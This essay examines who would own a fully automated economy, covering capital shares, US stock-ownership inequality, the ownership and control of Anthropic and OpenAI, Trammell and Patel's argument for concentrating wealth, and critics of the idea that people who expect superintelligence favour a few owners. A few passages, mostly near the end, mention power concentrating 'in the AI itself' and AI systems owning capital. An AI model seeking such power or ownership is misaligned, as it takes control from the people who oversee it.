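# Who should own an automated economy? Concentrated ownership, the views that favour it, and the case against

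## What does it mean to own an automated economy, and who owns capital now?

An automated economy is one in which machines do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Machines aren't paid wages, so the income from their work goes to their owners, who may be people, companies, foundations or governments. If there are only a few owners, most income goes to them unless a government taxes it and passes it on. Widespread ownership could support nearly everyone without anybody needing a job. Arguments about which of these outcomes is likelier, and which is better, often become confused early on because people use words like "own" loosely.

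### Capital, labour and full automation

Capital is everything productive besides human labour. In the economist Philip Trammell's example of a barber shop, from *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the chair and scissors are capital and the haircutting is labour. Software, chips, robots and data centres are also capital.

Suppose the shop has $1,000 left after paying for shampoo and electricity. If $700 goes to the barbers as wages and $300 to the owner of the premises and equipment, the labour share of income is 70% and the capital share is 30%. A barber who owns the shop receives both. Statisticians calculate the same shares for whole countries. In the developed world the capital share has historically moved between 20% and 40%, according to Trammell, though in the US nonfarm business sector it has recently been as high as 44%.

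Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Definitions vary, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has defined it as AI that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both terms describe what a system can do, not how much of the economy runs on it. Even with AGI, an economy without robots would still need people for physical work such as laying pipes.

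Full automation, by contrast, is a condition of the whole economy. Trammell uses the phrase for a situation where machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and where capital is abundant, so that labour no longer limits production. People might still work, for example as athletes whom fans pay to watch, and their wages might even be very high. But the capital share of income would climb towards 100%, because extra machines would stay useful without extra workers to run them, and the distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of capital.

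### Owning is not the same as controlling

Ownership normally combines a right to the income from a thing with the power to decide how to use it. Companies often separate the two. Suppose a firm has 100 shares, each entitled to one hundredth of the profits. The founders keep 10 shares that carry ten votes each, and the public buys the other 90, which carry one vote each. The public then receives 90% of the profits, but the founders can outvote it by 100 to 90.

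The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, sketched share classes of this kind for a future AGI company, with one, ten and a thousand votes per share. He proposed that such companies sell shares to investors all over the world, ideally spreading both the profits and the votes widely.

Ownership is concentrated when a small group holds most of the capital that produces income, regardless of how many firms there are. One company could build every robot and have a billion shareholders, and one family could own a thousand competing companies. Antitrust law is therefore a weak tool against concentrated ownership, because when a court breaks up a monopoly, the old shareholders typically end up with shares in each of the new companies.

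### How unequally Americans own capital

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It equals the average difference in holdings across all pairs of people, divided by twice the average holding. For example, if a tenth of a large population splits everything equally and the other nine-tenths have nothing, the coefficient is 0.9.

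Trammell puts the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half their wealth in real estate, typically the home they live in, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building or running data centres.

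Shares in public companies are a better proxy for the kind of capital that automation would make more productive, and far fewer people own them. In 2023 American households divided their public stock like this:

| Households, by wealth | Share of household stock |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Bottom 50% | 1% |

If everyone within each group held the same amount, those four numbers would give a Gini coefficient of 0.90. Holdings within the top 1% are very unequal, so Trammell thinks the true figure is probably well above that. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock.

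Newer data look slightly less lopsided. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026) reports that the top 1% held $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025. The Federal Reserve also reports $20.9 trillion for the next 9% and a 1.1% share for the bottom half. Of an estimated household total of roughly $56.5 trillion, the top 1% held about 50%, the next 9% about 37%, the next 40% about 12% and the bottom half about 1%. These shares imply a Gini coefficient of about 0.87, before allowing for inequality within each group. That inequality is large, as the top 0.1% alone held $13.3 trillion in the same quarter, nearly half of the top 1%'s holdings, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

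The gap between the two sets of figures may come partly from definitions (the newer series count mutual funds) or revisions, so it is not good evidence that ownership is spreading out. The dollar amounts suggest the opposite, since the top 1% added about $4.4 trillion in stock over the year to the third quarter of 2025 while the bottom half's share barely moved. Stocks, the asset Americans own most unequally, are also taking up more of their total wealth. They made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000.

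Private companies, whose shares do not trade on an exchange, have even fewer owners. Trammell estimates that they account for 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Until recently, they included some of the most important AI developers.

### Who owns the AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The next day it announced that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The shares sold for a record total of about $93.5 billion but represent only around 8% of the company. The table combines the company's filings with press reports based on them.

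| Holder | Approximate share of Anthropic | Votes on general stockholder matters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | 12.6% | 50.1%, through one special share |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
| Buyers in the public offering | 8% | One per share |
| Staff, venture firms and other investors | About half | One per share, but none on the stock reserved mainly for business partners |

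The special share held by Anthropic's founders is an extreme case of control without ownership. It carries 50.1% of the votes but no right to any profit, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders' income comes from ordinary holdings of 237 to 241 million shares each. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) valued these at about $20 billion per founder in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*.

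However, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of the directors, rather than the founders doing so. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their job is to help balance profit against Anthropic's stated public purpose. How much this limits the founders is debatable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

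All seven founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. If they keep them, they will give up much of their income from the company, but not necessarily their votes. The special share is separate from their other stock, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, already votes the shares of two charities.

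Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than its seven founders combined, but neither has a vote. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted all of them into stock, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Even without a seat on the board, both companies have some influence because Anthropic buys computing power from them and sells through their cloud marketplaces. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

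Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, but according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, none of the firms owns more than 5% of the company.

A charity has the place in OpenAI's ownership that the founders have in Anthropic's. After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and investors and staff the rest. Of the two large holders, only the Foundation appoints the board (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). Later fundraising may have diluted these stakes. The Foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and the Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

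OpenAI's history also shows that voting rights don't always reveal who controls a company. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which had full legal authority, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors behind the firing were soon gone. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) coins the word "superstakeholders" for groups like these, the scarce staff and indispensable suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and can sway a company's decisions whatever its charter provides. If AI comes to do the work of those scarce staff, their leverage would presumably shrink, and formal arrangements would matter more than they do today.

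Google develops its Gemini models in-house, so they belong to the shareholders of its listed parent, Alphabet. Those shareholders also own part of Anthropic through Google's stake, just as Microsoft's shareholders own part of OpenAI. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, described such stakes as hedges on the technology firms' own AI work. The stakes also meant that anyone with a few Alphabet or Microsoft shares indirectly owned a small part of a private AI developer years before it sold stock to the public.

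### What pension and index funds change

Most people who own any of this do so through a fund. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the largest American firms, so each saver holds a tiny piece of all of them. Pension funds pool retirement savings in a similar way, and pension wealth is spread much more evenly than stock. In defined-contribution plans, where a worker builds up an invested pot, the richest 1% hold about 12% of the total. This figure adds together two groups in the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* (2026) and its companion series for the top 0.1%. In defined-benefit plans, where an employer promises a set income, the richest 1% hold under 7%, according to the Federal Reserve. They hold around half of household stock outside pensions.

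Funds carry some of the profits of automation to people who would never pick a share themselves, but they spread ownership less than their size suggests. A saver's piece of an index fund is proportional to what the saver put in, so indexing changes which companies people own but not how much each person owns. Somebody with no savings gets nothing. A retiree on a promised pension gets the promised amount, even if AI stocks triple. Funds that track listed shares cannot buy into a company directly until it lists, by which time the founders, early staff and private investors have already gained from its fastest growth. The fund's manager generally casts the shareholder votes, so even very wide ownership through funds can leave control with a few managers.

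### Predicting, accepting and wanting

People who write about an economy with few owners take at least three attitudes to it, and readers often mistake one for another.

Trammell predicts that without a steep tax on capital, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs. The essay also discusses taxes that might prevent this outcome, but leaves open what the best distribution would be.

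Bostrom is willing to accept a good deal of inequality in who owns AGI. Selling shares on the open market would leave poor countries with very little influence per person, which he calls unfortunate before asking, "compared to what?" He compares it with a project run by the US government. If all Americans had equal stakes in that project and nobody else had any, about 96% of humanity would hold nothing, and the global Gini coefficient would be roughly 0.96. He guesses that the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. The strength of this argument depends on which alternatives are considered. A coefficient of 0.9 would look terrible next to a scheme that gave every person on earth one share, but Bostrom replies that the people who now hold power would be unlikely to agree to anything so inclusive.

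Wanting concentrated ownership is a stronger position than either. One way to distinguish it from accepting concentration would be to offer the person wide ownership with the same growth and safety. Someone who merely accepts concentration would take the offer, while someone who wants it would refuse, perhaps because they think the founders earned their stakes or that a select few are fitter to steer the future than the public. A person might also accept the offer for income but refuse it for control, if they want billions of people to share the profits but only seven to hold the votes.

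This matters for what might be called the convergence claim, that people who expect superintelligence end up favouring an economy owned by a few, whatever their other disagreements. A forecast like Trammell's is not evidence for that claim. Nor is buying AI shares, which makes sense for anyone who expects the owners to do well, including someone who dreads that outcome. An argument like Bostrom's supports at most a weak version, in which people put up with concentration because they think the realistic alternatives are worse. The strong version requires people who would reject wide ownership even if they had to give up nothing to get it.

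## Why would full automation concentrate wealth, and what could stop it?

Trammell's forecast that a few people will eventually own nearly everything depends on two claims: that most income will go to capital, and that capital will be owned by fewer and fewer people. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the argument in December 2025, adapting an older one by the French economist Thomas Piketty.

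### Why piling up capital used to help workers

Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily or something like a war interrupts the process. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on what they save. Their capital therefore grows faster, which gives them still more income to save.

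Trammell and Patel, like most economists, think this was wrong about the past. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands. When hammers multiply faster than hands, the income from owning a hammer falls and the wages of people who can use one rise. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few families own all the wells. If every family digs more wells, they have far more water to sell, but the price may fall so much that they earn less and the people who buy the water benefit.

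How far the price of capital falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, written here as s, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, s is 2. Above one, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and below one they are gross complements. In the standard model with a constant s,

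capital income / labour income = [a/(1−a)] × k^((s−1)/s)

where k is capital per worker, set to 1 today, and a is today's capital share. The exponent combines two effects. The quantity of capital per worker rises in proportion to k, while the income from each unit, relative to the wage, falls in proportion to k^(1/s). If s is below one, the fall outweighs the rise.

Take a capital share of one third, so that owners get 50 cents for every dollar paid in wages, and let capital per worker rise tenfold:

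| Elasticity s | Exponent on k | Capital income per $1 of wages | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | $0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | $0.50 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | $1.58 | 61% |

If capital grows tenfold and s is 0.5, owners' income falls to about a fifth of its former level and wages roughly double. If s is 2, owners' income rises more than fivefold and wages rise by about 70%, so workers become richer while their share of total income shrinks. With s still at 2, a hundredfold rise in capital would take the capital share to 83%, and a ten-thousandfold rise would take it to 98%.

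Real economies have accumulated a lot of capital per worker without the capital share falling to 5%. The usual explanation is that inventions mostly make labour more productive. A worker with an excavator does the job of many workers with shovels. So k should measure capital per unit of effective labour, which has grown much more slowly than capital per worker.

### What the estimates of s can and can't settle

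Two reviews of published estimates both put s below one, though they disagree about the number. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pools 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and puts the long-run figure for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. With s in that range, a tenfold rise in capital in the example above would cut the capital share to between 3% and 26%. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collects 3,186 estimates, which average 0.9. The average drops to 0.3 after correcting for three problems, the largest being that journals tend to publish some results more readily than others.

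Growth rates also count against Piketty's account. If capital could already replace labour easily, accumulation could sustain growth by itself, and each better machine could raise the growth rate permanently. The richest economies have instead grown at a fairly steady pace for centuries. Piketty's main evidence was that Britain and France had relatively little capital in the middle of the twentieth century, and that the capital share dipped at the same time. If capital and labour were complements, the share should have risen. Trammell and Patel point out that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and prices.

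We can infer little about s under full automation from these estimates, because they all come from economies in which people had to build, run or repair the machines. A tractor needs a driver, so a farm with more tractors than drivers gains little from another one. If robots can drive, build and fix the tractors, the shortage of drivers no longer matters. Trammell and Patel expect s to rise above one in that case, which would bring capital-driven growth, in which output is proportional to capital and the saving rate determines how fast the economy grows.

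AI that falls short of full automation could instead raise the labour share. If people remained essential for some important goods while everything else became cheap, spending would shift towards those goods, a shift economists call the Baumol effect. Trammell said in a 2026 interview with Patel that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. Even for American computers and electronics, about half the value goes to labour once the whole supply chain is counted.

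### The labour share in 2026

The American labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It averaged 62.4% in the 1980s and has averaged 55.5% since the start of 2020 (S&P Global, 2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

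Corporate profits meanwhile rose by $400.9 billion, or 9%, in the second quarter, according to official figures cited in Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. That total covers every industry, so we can't tell from it how much of the rise came from AI.

The timing of the fall in the labour share doesn't fit well with the process that Trammell and Patel describe, because most of the fall came before modern chatbots existed. The share was 63.9% at the beginning of 2000, and a chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% by the 2010s. The New York Fed (2026) found that the decline since the pandemic followed the business cycle in much the same way as earlier declines. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks that the economy's surprising productivity gains also predate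 AI, according to *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026).

Even the long decline is in some doubt. Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel about research in which the decline disappears if statisticians keep the same accounting rules throughout. A real decline could also have other causes, such as companies gaining the power to charge higher prices. The 2026 data are compatible with the forecast but weak evidence for it.

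### How unequal saving and unequal returns add up

Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone in a fully automated economy paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. They don't expect it to settle, though, because people save different amounts and earn different returns.

Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, have no wages and earn 10% a year. One saves 90% of its income, so its fortune grows by 9% a year. The other saves 60%, so its fortune grows by 6%. After 50 years the first family has about four times as much as the second. If returns were 30%, as they might be in a fast-growing automated economy, the same saving habits would leave it with about forty times as much. Today, wages rise and returns fall as capital accumulates, which tends to narrow such gaps. With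 s above one and almost no wages, that effect mostly disappears.

The rich have historically saved a larger share of their income, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because any group that keeps saving more than the others will eventually be among the richest.

Returns differ partly because good investing has fixed costs. A fund manager's research costs about the same for $1 million as for $1 billion, so it uses up a smaller share of the larger sum. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. If the thriftier family also earned 12% while the other earned 10%, its lead after 50 years would be about ninefold instead of fourfold.

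Private companies widen the gap further. Much of a young technology firm's value lies in ideas that outsiders find hard to judge and that the firm doesn't want to publish. Small investors can't pay experts to examine the firm, as large investors can, so they offer less for the shares, and the firm has less reason to list on a stock exchange. Trammell and Patel add that extreme inequality would give firms even less reason to list, since few would bother with the paperwork "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

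This part of the argument looks weaker than the part about saving. Private firms still account for only about a fifth of corporate capital. In the later interview with Patel, Trammell expected the leading AI developers to go public before long, and Anthropic has since done so. AI could also make it cheaper to value private firms or to pool small savings.

For the first few decades, who owns capital at the start would matter much more than any of this. On the Federal Reserve's 2025 figures, the average household in the richest 1% holds more than 2,000 times as much stock as the average household in the bottom half. By contrast, if two people start with equal wealth and earn a 10% return, the one who saves 90% of their income takes half a century to become four times as rich as the one who saves 60%.

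### Inheritance, poor countries and risk

Most people today start adult life with little capital and own more by retirement because they save part of their wages. Wages give each generation a partly fresh start. Without them, people's wealth would depend on how much their parents had, how much of it the parents chose to pass on and how many children shared it. People can also become rich by founding a company, but this would stop working if machines took over entrepreneurship, because the machines' owners would collect the profits and leave the machines to their heirs.

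Family fortunes have often ended because somebody spent them. Trammell and Patel expect this to become rarer, because trusts already let people leave money to descendants while limiting how fast they can spend it. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. American law generally makes them spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation earning 10% can do so and still grow by about 5%.

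Bad investing has also broken up fortunes. Patel suggested that one reason the heirs of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller don't own everything is that, before index funds, it was hard to make a fortune grow as fast as the economy. A few companies created most of the value, and a family that didn't invest in them fell behind. Good AI advice might solve that problem for anyone with money to invest. If people also live much longer, fortunes will change hands less often.

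Countries could face a similar problem. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, largely because importing machines and know-how made their many poorly equipped workers much more productive. If capital can produce without workers, a large workforce would no longer be an advantage, and income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Oil or minerals could help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries (around half in South Africa).

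Imas thinks AI could either help or hurt poor countries. If they get cheap access to capable AI, they might skip stages of development, as Nigeria did when mobile banking spread there more widely than in Germany. But they might also lose their export markets to automated factories in rich countries. Trammell recommends that they start buying shares in the AI supply chain now.

The last part of Trammell and Patel's account concerns risk. Two families with equal wealth and equal saving rates can end up with very different fortunes if one invests too cautiously or too boldly. For example, if a bet wins 60% of the time and pays even money, someone who stakes a fifth of their wealth each round will typically grow about 2% richer per round. Staking only 2% gives growth of about 0.4%, while staking 60% shrinks wealth by about 8% a round, because recovering from a 60% loss takes a 150% gain. The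 Kelly rule is a formula for the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth.

If all investors save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly as the rule recommends will, over a long enough period, end up with nearly all the wealth. Trammell and Patel therefore advise anyone who wants a large share of the future but isn't rich yet to take unusually big risks, though they add that such a person will probably go broke.

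### Rising is not the same as reaching 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but doubts that it will approach 100%. For that to happen, either labour has to become worthless or capital has to grow without limit. People keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting to spend their money, a reward Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year.

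When s is above one, the return on capital falls towards a floor instead of towards zero. In the example with s at 2, the floor is a third of today's return. Capital keeps growing forever only if that floor is high enough to satisfy savers. Albrecht thinks fast progress makes this harder, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, the floor has to be at least 33%. Otherwise capital stops growing at some point, perhaps when its share of income is 70% or 80%.

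This is a fair criticism of the step from "easy to substitute" to "labour gets nothing". But obsolescence may slow the growth of capital less than it seems to. When a chip loses value because a better one has appeared, its owner loses money, as they would if it had burned out, but the economy has gained a better chip, so the effective amount of capital can keep growing. Chips have also held their value surprisingly well recently. According to Patel, by 2026 it cost more to rent an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, than it had three years earlier, though that may only reflect a temporary shortage.

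A capital share of 70% would still make incomes extremely unequal. Suppose the Gini coefficient is 0.4 for wages and 0.9 for capital income, and the people with the highest wages also own the most capital. The coefficient for all income would then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75, well above South Africa's 0.63, the highest on record. Albrecht's objection matters more for policy, because workers who still earn 30% of income can lose from taxes that discourage investment.

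### Work that people want from other people

Labour might keep its value even if machines could do everything, because customers sometimes care who does the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects people to spend more on services they want from a person as they get richer and machine-made goods get cheaper. Concerts are the obvious example, but Imas also has ordinary jobs in mind. AI could take over a doctor's paperwork and much of the diagnosis, but patients might still pay extra to hear the results from a person.

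Trammell takes this possibility seriously in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. It starts with a consumer whose satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only up to 1, so this consumer doesn't seem to care much about human services.

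Yet labour can still end up with nearly all the income. In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the benefit of one more unit of it. With L fixed at 1, labour gets about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then consumers gain almost nothing from another machine-made good, but still value another human performance as much as before.

Trammell nonetheless expects the labour share to fall in the long run, mainly because machines will also produce new kinds of goods. Trammell imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, when people bought horses, cheese and yurts and sometimes paid singers. The economist might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and spend everything on songs. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones, and singers still get a tiny part of total spending. Coca-Cola's original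 drink similarly fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, because rivals kept inventing other sodas.

People also have limited time for human services. Going to a concert takes up an evening that could be spent on whatever entertainment AI has invented by then, so people might turn down the concert even if it were free. And a high labour share might not help most workers if nearly all the money went to a few famous performers.

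There is little evidence about what people want. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people paid real money for an art print, and paid much more if they believed a person had made it and it was the only copy. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they paid much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI-made one. So people do prefer human work, but that preference may not hold at the scale needed to employ billions of people. Imas told Patel that economists lack the consumer demand data to make a prediction, and offered the human-services story as a scenario to test.

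Even if most people strongly prefer human services, that might not be enough to stop wealth from concentrating, because the preferences that matter are those of the people with money. Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who pays martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta stock, where it finances data centres. If some owners never tire of accumulating, they will save the most and eventually do most of the spending, and little of it will go to human workers. Imas replied, correctly, that past industrialists built libraries and then died, but this doesn't fully answer Patel, who was partly worried about owners who don't die.

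### Who keeps the gains from a new technology?

AI developers may not keep much of the wealth they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business had captured about 2% of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s. Consumers got most of the rest through lower prices. Most of the growth that railways made possible, for example, went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

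Imas compared AI with electricity and social media in the interview with Patel. Everybody uses electricity, yet the companies that sell it have no special power over the economy, because most of the benefit goes to users. Social media platforms kept far more of the gains. AI might resemble electricity if free models that anyone can download stay only six to nine months behind the best ones. Developers would then struggle to charge much more than the cost of running their systems.

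That would ease the worry that three or four AI companies will own everything, but it is weaker evidence against the concentration of capital in general. When a technology gets cheap, the gains go largely to whoever owns the other things needed to use it. For most of modern history the most important of these was labour, so workers gained. Under full automation, the other things needed would be chips, power plants, robots and land, so the gains would go largely to their owners. Competition between AI developers could move income from Anthropic's shareholders to an electricity company's shareholders without any of it reaching people who own no shares.

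Trammell argued in the interview that an economy productive enough to automate most work would also make machine-made goods cheap very quickly, so even small savings would buy a lot. But someone with no savings and no wages would still need help from the state or charity, however low prices went.

### How much the forecast assumes

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the premises behind Trammell and Patel's conclusion and adds several they leave unstated. People have to survive, stay in charge of their investments and remain the main owners of capital, though AI systems might own it instead. Governments have to respect property on any scale and refrain from much redistribution for a very long time. Given all these premises, Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would grow without bound and calls this "basic math".

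Mowshowitz thinks the premises are unlikely to all be true at once. He argues that human property claims probably wouldn't remain undisturbed in a world with machines this capable, and that if voters did keep control, they would probably tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. Trammell and Patel can accept the point about voters, since their forecast explicitly covers only the case without a steep tax on capital. His doubt about property claims is a deeper disagreement, because a tax also requires a government that people still control.

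## Do people who expect superintelligence favour a few owners?

The strongest version of the convergence claim is that everyone who expects superintelligence favours concentrated ownership, including pessimists who think it may kill us, enthusiasts who want it sooner, and economists who only want to know what it would do to wages. A single counterexample, someone who expects superintelligence and wants wide ownership, would refute this. A weaker version, that people who expect superintelligence lean towards concentrated ownership more than others do, is harder to test and more interesting.

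### What critics of the AI industry claim

Several critics make arguments that could be mistaken for the convergence claim. The closest is O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, which argues that talk of superintelligence makes concentrated power look like "a tragic necessity". If extinction is possible, public debate seems like a luxury, and if AGI is inevitable, the companies racing to build it seem like the only ones who can govern it. But people who see concentrated power as a tragic necessity put up with it rather than favour it. O'Sullivan is also much more concerned with who makes the decisions than with who owns the shares.

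Other critics argue that the belief is useful to AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the power of large technology firms, uses the term "AGI mythology" in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* because it thinks the idea of a single, imminent and inevitable breakthrough benefits the firms that say they are building it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a similar argument against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions today. They argue that the companies make money if AI stays under control and that profits no longer matter if it kills everyone, so worrying about extinction costs a company nothing in the near term. This seems to overlook that people who fear extinction sometimes ask governments to stop the companies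 from making their main product.

Even if these critics are right that the expectation of superintelligence benefits AI companies, the people who hold it may not intend that. All of them might still want ownership of the companies divided equally among the world's eight billion people.

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres instead emphasise shared ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to take people beyond their biological limits, effective altruism and longtermism. Prospect uses the term to explain the quarrel behind Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI, between people who feared AI and people who wanted more of it. The acronym groups both camps together, as the convergence claim does. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace the effort to build AGI to the eugenics tradition and argue that it harms marginalised groups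 and centralises power. Their argument concerns the origins and effects of that effort, so a longtermist could accept all of it as history and still want the public to own the data centres.

In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2026) suggests that Silicon Valley's tycoons would like to remove much of political life from popular control, on the theory that societies, like companies, would flourish under superior managers. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center objects to concentrating power, resources and decisions in "an engineering elite", and recommends moving research money from centralised general intelligence to cooperative projects in the tradition of Wikipedia. But Milanovic is writing about a handful of founders, and many people who expect superintelligence are not founders.

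Fear is the most plausible reason that people who expect superintelligence would favour concentration, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, has described this best. Much of his essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) presented as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, concerns people who are afraid of AI. Buterin thinks their default plan leads to a minimal world government for AI. For example, some of them want a single multinational consortium to build superintelligence, and if it succeeded, it could dominate every state. He sees far too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it well.

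Buterin takes superintelligence as seriously as the people he is criticising, so he can't mean that everyone who expects it reaches the same conclusion. Like most of the others, he is talking about control.

### Getting from a forecast to a preference

Someone who favours a few owners because they expect superintelligence would have to reason roughly as follows. Machines will make human labour nearly worthless, and whoever leads in AI will stay ahead. Property rules will survive, so the leaders will keep what they own. Giving everybody access to superintelligence would be dangerous. Therefore a few people should own it.

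The part about leaders staying ahead depends on how AI improves. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, Buterin explained that if every system grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but the leader pulls away if growth is faster than exponential.

Suppose one developer's AI is 10% more capable than its rival's. If both double every year, the leader is still exactly 10% ahead after ten years. But better AI may speed up AI research so much that each system improves in proportion to the square of its capability. A system that starts at level c then reaches c/(1 − ct) at time t. With the rival starting at 1 and the leader at 1.1:

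| Time | Rival | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 110 | 11 times |

No real system would follow this formula for long, since it soon goes to infinity. Still, a small lead could become enormous before a shortage of chips or electricity slowed the leader down. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which whoever first finds a crucial improvement uses it to find all the others.

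Cost might have a similar effect. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that AI systems have been getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, whereas computers in the 1970s were getting smaller and more widely distributed. The few parties that can afford such systems might capture all the economic value they create. The post treats this as a danger and warns that power concentrated in a few entities, or in the AI itself, could be the "default path".

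If labour loses its value and property rules last, a few people will own nearly everything unless somebody intervenes. A person can believe this prediction and be appalled by it. Trammell and Patel predict this outcome but don't welcome it. In a note shared with Trammell's essay, Patel wrote that they saw no obvious solution and found it weird how little thought had gone into finding one.

The danger of wide access is a reason to limit who controls a superintelligent system, but not who owns it. If such a system could help any user design a plague, there is a case for letting only a few people run it. Most people shouldn't be allowed to operate a nuclear reactor, but that doesn't affect how many of them should own shares in the power company.

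Milanovic compares two ways to deal with a rising capital share. One is to give every citizen shares in the top AI companies and bar them from reselling those shares. The other is to nationalise the companies and pay the profits to citizens through a state fund. He expects the two to distribute income in similar ways and to differ mainly in who has control. He also thinks the argument for nationalising becomes stronger the more people fear AI, even though that fear is supposed to lead people who expect superintelligence to favour a few private owners.

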